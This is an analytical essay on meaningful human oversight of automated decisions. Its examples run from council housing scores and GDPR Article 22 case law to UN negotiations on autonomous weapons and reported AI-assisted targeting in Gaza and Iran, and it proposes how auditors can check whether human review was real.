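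Councillors might decide that nobody with an income above a published limit can join the housing waiting list. Software that applies this rule carries out the councillors' decision, provided the income figure is correct and the councillors considered the kind of household the rule affects. It is less clear how the rule should apply to someone whose income stopped last week. Control through rules therefore works best for simple, stable criteria, and people whose cases don't fit them need an easy way to reach an officer.

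Wood's argument can't be used to defend the office's score in the same way. Wood separates systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will, and gives AI decision support as the main example of the second kind. If the software recommends first and the officer defers to it, the officer isn't in control, despite formally making the decision. Wood grants that better design and training can change this. So a fully automatic income rule, written by councillors who understood it, may contain more human judgement than a complex score, even if an officer signs every result.

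### Worse results and misplaced blame

A person with real control can also make the results worse. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. An officer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong ones but overturns 80 of the right ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 120. Abbink and colleagues, who point out that a self-driving car is never drunk, warn against overrating human control for similar reasons.

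The strength of this objection depends on what control is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini give it three purposes: to prevent unlawful harm, to ensure that someone is accountable, and to leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. Extra errors count directly against only the first purpose. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if the average result is no better. Still, 20 more wrong decisions are a serious problem, so the office should find out in which kinds of cases its officers improve decisions and concentrate their time on those.

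A reviewer with too little control may serve mainly as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian after it failed to brake in time and its operator didn't intervene. Abbink and colleagues report that the legal case found only the operator liable, although American safety investigators named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause.

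Defenders of meaningful human control share this worry. Abbink and colleagues argue that people must first be in control by some independent standard, and that the law can't simply declare them in control in order to have someone to hold accountable. Roff and Moyes want accountability to reach the organisations that produce a system as well as its user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give operators a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do their job, and designers a duty to make that check possible. An officer with two minutes per file should therefore tell the manager that the caseload prevents a proper decision. If the manager changes nothing, most of the responsibility for the unread refusals belongs to the manager.

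Control, accuracy and responsibility can therefore come apart, and a checker should record them separately.

| What happened | Did a person control the decision? | Was it correct under the policy? | Who is mainly responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer with no time to read signs a refusal that happens to be right | No | Yes | The manager who set the caseload |
| An officer reads the file carefully but misjudges a medical letter | Yes | No | The officer |
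| An officer properly applies a policy that councillors designed to keep out disabled people | Yes | Yes | The councillors, and perhaps the officer |
| A manager switches on automatic refusals without testing them, and one is wrong | No | No | The manager |

The third row follows from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's point that people can have full control of a system and use it for bad ends. The last row resembles the drunk driver's case, because the manager didn't control that particular refusal but chose to create the conditions for it. Legal liability is a separate question, with its own tests for automated decisions. Some forms of liability require neither knowledge nor intent, so if a council pays compensation for a wrongful refusal, that doesn't show that any of its officers made the decision.

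## Decisions about individuals under data protection and AI law

A 1995 EU directive restricted fully automated decisions on matters such as people's credit and performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, replaced it in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU, then replaced it in 2026. The EU's AI Act adds duties on human oversight, but these don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

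### What "solely" means

Article 22 applies to a decision about an individual that relies solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that protects the person's interests, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent grounds, the person can also give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the EU's top court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

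An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each result. To prevent this, joint guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, last revised in 2018, require that the reviewer consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), British and European regulators both advised that reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

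The regulators' test requires both authority and competence. A housing officer who is free to reject the score but doesn't know what it measures would fail, and so would one who knows exactly where the score goes wrong but needs a manager's permission to depart from it. An officer who reads every file and agrees with the score 95% of the time could still pass, because agreeing with the score often isn't the same as applying it routinely.

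### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders. After receiving SCHUFA's information, a bank refused a loan to a person whom the court papers call OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase some of the data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions. The regulator in the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the state. The court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22.

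In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could describe its score as mere preparation, and the bank could point to an employee who had approved the refusal. OQ would then have had no way to challenge the part of the process that mattered most.

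SafeRent, the tenant-screening company in Mary Louis's case, used much the same defence in an American court. That defence would probably fail in the EU if the landlord had drawn strongly on the score.

Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only if the lender relies on it strongly. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog points out, and did not examine lending records itself. The CJEU noted that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. A lender that also studies payslips, and often lends to people with low scores, could reasonably argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

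A checker therefore needs to look at what happens to people with low scores. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses all 1,000 with insufficient scores. Its staff also refuse 900 of the other 9,000 applicants, whose scores were sufficient. Nobody with a low score got a loan, so the staff's review did nothing for someone in OQ's position, even though the staff departed from the score in 9% of all cases and so appear to be reviewing actively.

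If one organisation both calculates the score and issues the refusal, no second company can pass responsibility back to it. The main issue is then whether the organisation's own reviewer had any real influence on the decision.

### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such reviewers in April 2023. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no person had made a meaningful decision. In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's account of its staff's investigations. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the appeals court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

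Uber lost because it didn't prove that its employees had properly reviewed the cases. The court didn't need to find that no employee had ever looked at them. An organisation with conscientious reviewers could therefore lose in the same way if it kept no record of their work.

In a related case, six Uber drivers sought their personal data and information on how Uber's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar claim. The appeals court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. These rulings concerned access to information rather than dismissal, but workers often need such information to show that a machine made a decision.

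### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a bill called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including Uber's. If a person could make a decision equally well, that can currently count against an organisation's claim that automation is necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, this possibility would no longer be enough by itself to defeat the claim. Uber could then argue that automated fraud checks were necessary for its contracts with drivers.

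The study also warns that companies would have broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. These are predictions from a trade-union body, and a court might apply the new wording differently. But losing access would matter even where Article 22 still protected the worker, because the Amsterdam drivers built their claims on information that the companies held.

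EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's text would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The first compromise draft by the EU's member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), described Article 22 as a right again but kept the looser test for contracts. It also added that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

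None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

### The British and Dutch tests

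The UK has already made a larger change. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). An organisation can now make significant decisions solely by automated means in most cases, provided it tells the people affected about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

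The main exception is for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, even in part. If such a decision is solely automated, it requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that covers the decision. Many housing applications contain medical letters, and if those letters affect the score, the British housing office would have to meet this stricter rule.

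The same Act requires much less human involvement from the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as entirely automated if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An officer who had a "reject" button but never used it would meet that test, whereas the ordinary test requires meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out its view of "meaningful" in draft guidance updated on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

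- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every person, and the organisation should keep a record of how it was done. Spot checks aren't enough, because if the office checked one in 20 of 2,000 refusals, 1,900 applicants would not have had a human decision. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the limit. The ICO considers this a decision without meaningful human involvement.

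Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, so Wood's idea that people can control a system through rules they set in advance has limited application here. But the ICO treats very simple rules differently. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software applies that choice, a person has made the decision and the software hasn't made a separate one. The councillors' published income limit is probably a rule of this kind. A lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, payments and behaviour does make a separate decision, and the housing office's score closely resembles that system.

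This is guidance, and courts may interpret the Act differently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version before the end of 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of British organisations using AI reported checking automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. But respondents judged their own practice, and we can't tell from the survey whether the checks would meet the ICO's criteria. According to Inside Privacy, a separate ICO report on recruitment found that tools described as decision support often ran without meaningful human involvement. An employer's description of its tool as decision support is therefore weak evidence that a human makes the decision.

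The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in 2025. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect a reviewer's judgement. These questions direct more attention to the organisation. For example, a housing officer might have full authority and good training, but work with a screen that shows the score in large red figures and hides the applicant's letter behind several clicks. Someone who checked only the officer's powers could miss that problem.

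### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems before anyone challenges a particular decision. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The Act's introductory text mentions housing assistance, so the office's score would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the customer to carry out.

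Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the housing office, the supplier would therefore have to explain that the score misjudges gaps in address history, and the council would have to give officers the time and power to act on that information.

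Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. With most other systems, an office could comply with Article 14 through supervision and a stop button while still making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it has to check its compliance with each law separately.

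Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the amending law that took effect in July postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit and public benefits. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights this delay, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office, but no new standard of oversight. The Act also has transitional rules for systems already in use, so a different date may apply to an office with an older score.

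### False assumptions about oversight

An office can have a reviewer, a procedure and an override button and still exercise no real oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The examples are a useful guide to what a checker might overlook, but the paper doesn't interpret the law or show how often oversight fails.

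A human supervisor does not necessarily stop a decision from being automated. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is acting on its own and build its safeguards accordingly. This precaution is sensible because it doesn't require proof of what each officer was thinking.

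Organisations also assume that reviewers can use the authority they hold on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, which would have been enough to pass a test of authority based only on the written procedure. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

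Even reviewers with real power may have the wrong incentives. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them more for the number issued than for accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who list four necessary conditions for effective oversight: means to intervene, information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions". The last condition goes beyond the authority and competence that Article 22's guidelines require. The housing office should check whether it rewards officers for clearing cases quickly, because such rewards could undo good training.

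An office also can't rely on the system to pass difficult cases to a person, because software may not recognise that a case is unusual or may have no way to hand it over. The woman who had fled a violent partner would receive a low score with no warning. Explanations aren't a reliable fix either. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, cited by the EDPS, participants made significantly worse choices of antidepressant when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. An office that lists reasons beside each score should test whether officers then catch more errors or fewer.

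### The housing office, test by test

Suppose the software recommends 2,000 refusals out of 10,000 applications. Officers change 10 of these to acceptances and sign the other 1,990. The log shows that officers opened the applicant's file before deciding in only 300 of the 2,000 cases, including the 10 they changed. That leaves 290 refusals where someone opened the file and 1,700 where nobody did. The table assumes that the office is in Britain for the British row and in the EU for the other rows.

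| Test | Result at the office | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22: is the effect significant? | Yes, because the refusal denies someone housing support | The refusal letter and the council's allocation rules |
| Article 22: is the decision solely automated? | Almost certainly for the 1,700; unclear for the 290 | Times at which officers opened and signed each file |
| Article 22: is there a permitted ground? | The 1,700 fail unless a law authorises automated refusals and provides safeguards | The legal ground in the office's data protection assessment |
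| SCHUFA: does the office draw strongly on the score? | Probably, since 99.5% of the recommendations ended in refusal | Outcomes for every applicant with a low score |
| Amsterdam: can the office prove that people intervened? | Not for the 1,700, and for the 290 only with better records | Notes of contact with applicants, officers' written powers, reasons for each decision |
| UK: is there meaningful involvement, and if not, are there safeguards? | None for the 1,700, so they need safeguards, and a stricter legal basis if the score uses health data | Notices to applicants, the process for contesting a refusal, a list of the score's inputs |
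| Dutch guidance: do the screen and workload allow a real review? | Fails if officers see the score first and have no time for the letter | Screenshots, caseload targets, staffing figures |
| AI Act, from December 2027: can officers understand and override the score? | The supplier fails if it hides the known flaw; the council fails if officers lack training or authority | The supplier's instructions, training records, tests of the override function |

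Consent is unlikely to justify the 1,700 refusals in the EU, because someone who needs a home can't freely refuse the council's terms. The contract ground is also a poor fit for a public body deciding who may join a waiting list. The SCHUFA row matters most if an outside company issues the score as its own product, as SCHUFA did, because that company could then have duties under Article 22 as well. If the company only runs the software on the council's behalf, the council is responsible for both the score and the refusal.

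The 290 refusals need a closer look because an officer can open a file without reading it. Staff timesheets are a second check. If officers recorded 75 hours on the 300 files, they had an average of 15 minutes for each, which is plausible. If they recorded only five hours, the average is one minute.

Officers could note one relevant fact from the applicant's letter and explain how it affected the decision. This would be a better record than a box marked "I have reviewed this case", which would add little because an officer can tick it 50 times in a few minutes. The system should save each note, with the time, before it reveals the score. Officers may start pasting in the same sentence, so the checker should search the notes for repeats.

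Reading all 2,000 files for 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. A British office that couldn't spare that time could instead acknowledge that the 1,700 refusals were automated and provide the required safeguards, if the rules on health data allowed it. If a fifth of those applicants contested the result, officers would spend 85 hours reading 340 files. But this approach relies on applicants to spot the mistakes, and someone sleeping on a friend's sofa may never open the letter that explains how to object.

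## Decisions to use force

Nobody can undo a lethal strike, so human control over force has to work before the weapon hits. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The main rules on attacks come from international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

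### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person approves each strike. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the core of an autonomous weapon's definition. The same software can be a decision-support system if it sends its list of targets to an officer, or part of an autonomous weapon if it sends the list straight to an armed drone.

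Human control over an autonomous weapon can fail between activation and the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explains that the weapon strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile, so its user can't know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. For example, a commander might correctly judge that a road carries only military vehicles and release the weapon, but a convoy of refugees might arrive an hour later.

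Limits on area and time reduce this risk. Suppose civilian vehicles that resemble the target profile appear at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours would encounter 100 × 6 × 0.01 = 6 on average. One that searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour would encounter 0.02 on average, or about one in every 50 missions. A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage even if the commander has misjudged the area.

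With decision support, control can fail at approval. The approver may have too little time, see only the system's conclusion, or follow it out of automation bias. The American military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, it helps frontline operators identify and strike targets, with approval through the chain of command.

### The UN text of September 2026

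The UN talks concern only the first type. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The convention's group of governmental experts adopted a final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The report isn't binding, but it contains elements that states could use in a treaty.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

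The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how to read this description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether it applies depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. It still applies if a person gives the weapon a category of targets, such as tanks, because the weapon chooses which tanks to hit. It apparently doesn't apply if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation.

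Read literally, paragraph 25 covers a weapon that can fire without approval, even when its operators choose to approve each target themselves. It doesn't cover a program that only recommends targets, unless someone connects the program to a weapon that acts on its output. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari warns that the loose phrase "operating together" could extend the paragraph to sensors and analytical software merely because they might supply data to such a weapon. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that isn't a weapon.

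The report also says that "control and human judgment" are needed to uphold the law, and paragraph 36 concerns the measures for achieving this. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, shows delegates debating a draft with these measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- the ability to limit an operation by type of target, duration and area
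- no change by the system to its mission parameters unless a person makes or authorises it
- the ability to deactivate the system

Some of this changed before the report was finished. On the last day, Turkey still referred to the rule on mission parameters as paragraph 36D. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later. In it, France named limits on changes to mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying judgement and control, and Brazil said a baseline of measures had survived. None of them listed the surviving measures, so anyone applying paragraph 36 needs the report's own wording.

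### What states cut

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific but still not a full set of obligations. It was provisional, and most of its measures on human control were worded as things states "should" do.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By the end of the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
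| Limits on an operation | Types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | The chair's proposal in the final week left out the number of engagements |
| Changes a system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Missing, according to France |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition missing, according to Brazil |
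| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | States to refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | The chair removed this on 3 September |
| Design and development | The rules apply to both | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Cut |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and reports that the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had required all four, and the ICRC (2026) had defended them as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement in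 particular. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The chair gave a procedural reason for removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In another United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" might have weakened duties states already have.

Human Rights Watch also says the final text narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. This may overstate the change, because the chair and Brazil both describe the adopted wording as international law "applicable in armed conflict". That wording resembles an American proposal, which Norway had read as still including human rights law wherever it applies in war.

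Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway argued that making a weapon stop for new authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep it in line with the commander's intentions. Others considered the limit redundant because the text already mentioned the scale of an operation.

### Judgement before launch, or for as long as the weapon operates

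Delegates argued at length about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel said the older phrase suggested that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could imply that a machine may control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise wanted "human" attached to both terms.

The chair's proposal in the final week tried to reconcile these views. It let people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Norway replied that this wording suggested a decision before activation was enough, although the law requires attackers to take constant care and reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a commander could make the decision in good faith and then be unable to restrain the weapon.

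Ireland had already proposed wording that would require people to remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that under the proposal people would not need constant control, only the ability to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

Norway's reading is persuasive for weapons that search for a long time. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object that the weapon will hit. Nobody can complete that check at activation if the weapon hasn't yet found its target. A commander can settle nearly everything in advance for a ship's missile defence over empty sea, but much of the relevant information doesn't exist at launch if the weapon will circle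 a town for six hours.

### What each side wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and that users should treat the measures as a minimum. It doesn't ask for direct control of the weapon in every case. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house that fighters are using would not qualify, because the fighters might leave before the weapon arrives.

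Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, bases its case on responsibility. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates said that existing law doesn't require "human control" and that the term could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan later distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The distinction is useful because an officer can be careful and still launch a weapon that nobody can stop.

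Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form and method. It also claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent.

Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Its opponents Norway, Pakistan and the Red Cross don't demand constant control either. There is sharper disagreement over a treaty. Turkey said the group's work should not become the basis for one, while Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

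Of those 76 states, 70 belong to the convention, making up 55% of its members. But a majority can't overrule an objection where decisions need consensus, as the Review Conference in November showed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start formal treaty negotiations failed.

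The conference instead gave states two more years, until 2028, to work on a possible framework of rules and other measures, and left open what legal form the framework would take. Singapore had argued beforehand that a treaty would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Brazil's ambassador complained afterward that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Both points are fair. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

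### The American standard

The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the policy explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of human judgement can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Judgement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who understands a weapon and releases it in a suitable place could therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets the weapon later selects.

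The directive also has some firmer requirements, most of which were already in the 2012 version. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though some defences of crewed bases and ships are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

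The directive doesn't specify how much time or what evidence an operator needs, so the phrase "appropriate levels" can't by itself show whether a person had control. An inspector should ask for the test results, the limits on time and area, and the record of the senior review, and should use the version of the directive in force when officials approved the weapon. Because the directive governs weapons, it is less useful for a separate program that only recommends targets.

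### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of such a program concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Most of the public detail comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

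One person could check a list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. The list was not a count of strikes, but the difference shows how much review time a short check cuts.

According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections and found that about 90% belonged to an armed group. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it did not belong to one. The approver's reported check could catch an error that pointed to a woman, but it could not show that a man on the list was not a militant. It would therefore fail the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because the most important fact, whether the man was a militant, couldn't change the outcome. Even if the label was correct, the approver would still have to judge whether an attack would cause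 excessive civilian harm.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions.

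In both accounts, software supplies information and people approve targets. The accounts disagree about what people did between receiving the information and approving a target. Testimony from six officers is better evidence than testimony from one, but outsiders can't question them. A written rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show that they did. Logs of when analysts opened and approved each file could settle much of the disagreement, but neither account includes any.

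### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same question about decisions made at greater speed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, which Palantir supplies, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The explanation for that strike still comes from press reports, which cite American officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario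 Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The pace alone doesn't show that approvals were hasty. One officer approving all 1,000 targets in turn would have had 86 seconds for each, while 50 teams sharing the work around the clock could have had 72 minutes for each. An investigator would need to know how many people approved targets and how long each approval took.

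More time might not have helped either, because if the file showed an old image and described the site as military, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. The most important records are therefore those that show when the imagery was taken, what later information existed about the school, and who received the reported warnings. They would show whether the approver lacked the facts or had them and approved the strike anyway.

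In a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and that a federal appeals court upheld this designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August.

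### Extending meaningful human control to decision support

Daniele Amoroso, Diego Mauri and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose extending meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems. This could fill a gap in the UN text, because paragraph 25 covers only systems that can kill without an operator's intervention. It doesn't cover a system that needs someone to click "approve" before it can attack, however little that person knows. It also wouldn't cover the 20-second approvals that Abraham's sources describe.

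An extension could draw on the conditions that Amoroso and Tamburrini set for weapons in 2019. Software could offer several candidates for a person to choose from, but the person could simply approve the software's single choice only as an agreed exception. The approver's screen should also show the date of each piece of evidence, to guard against what reportedly happened in Minab.

The law already requires whoever approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether the suggestion came from software or a colleague. One objection to setting minimum working conditions for approvers is that this duty is enough. Israel made a similar argument about weapons at the UN, where it said that judgement and control are possible ways to comply with the law and not separate rules. But the duty doesn't specify how many approvers an army must employ or what their screens must show.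 Minimum working conditions would make it easier to find out whether anyone could have carried out the duty.

Deciding what a rule should cover is harder. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all support decisions to attack, so a rule covering all of them would be unworkable. A narrower rule could apply only to software that nominates particular people or places as targets. Even then, governments that resisted the word "control" for weapons would probably resist it for intelligence software, and adding such software to the UN talks could delay an agreement on weapons.

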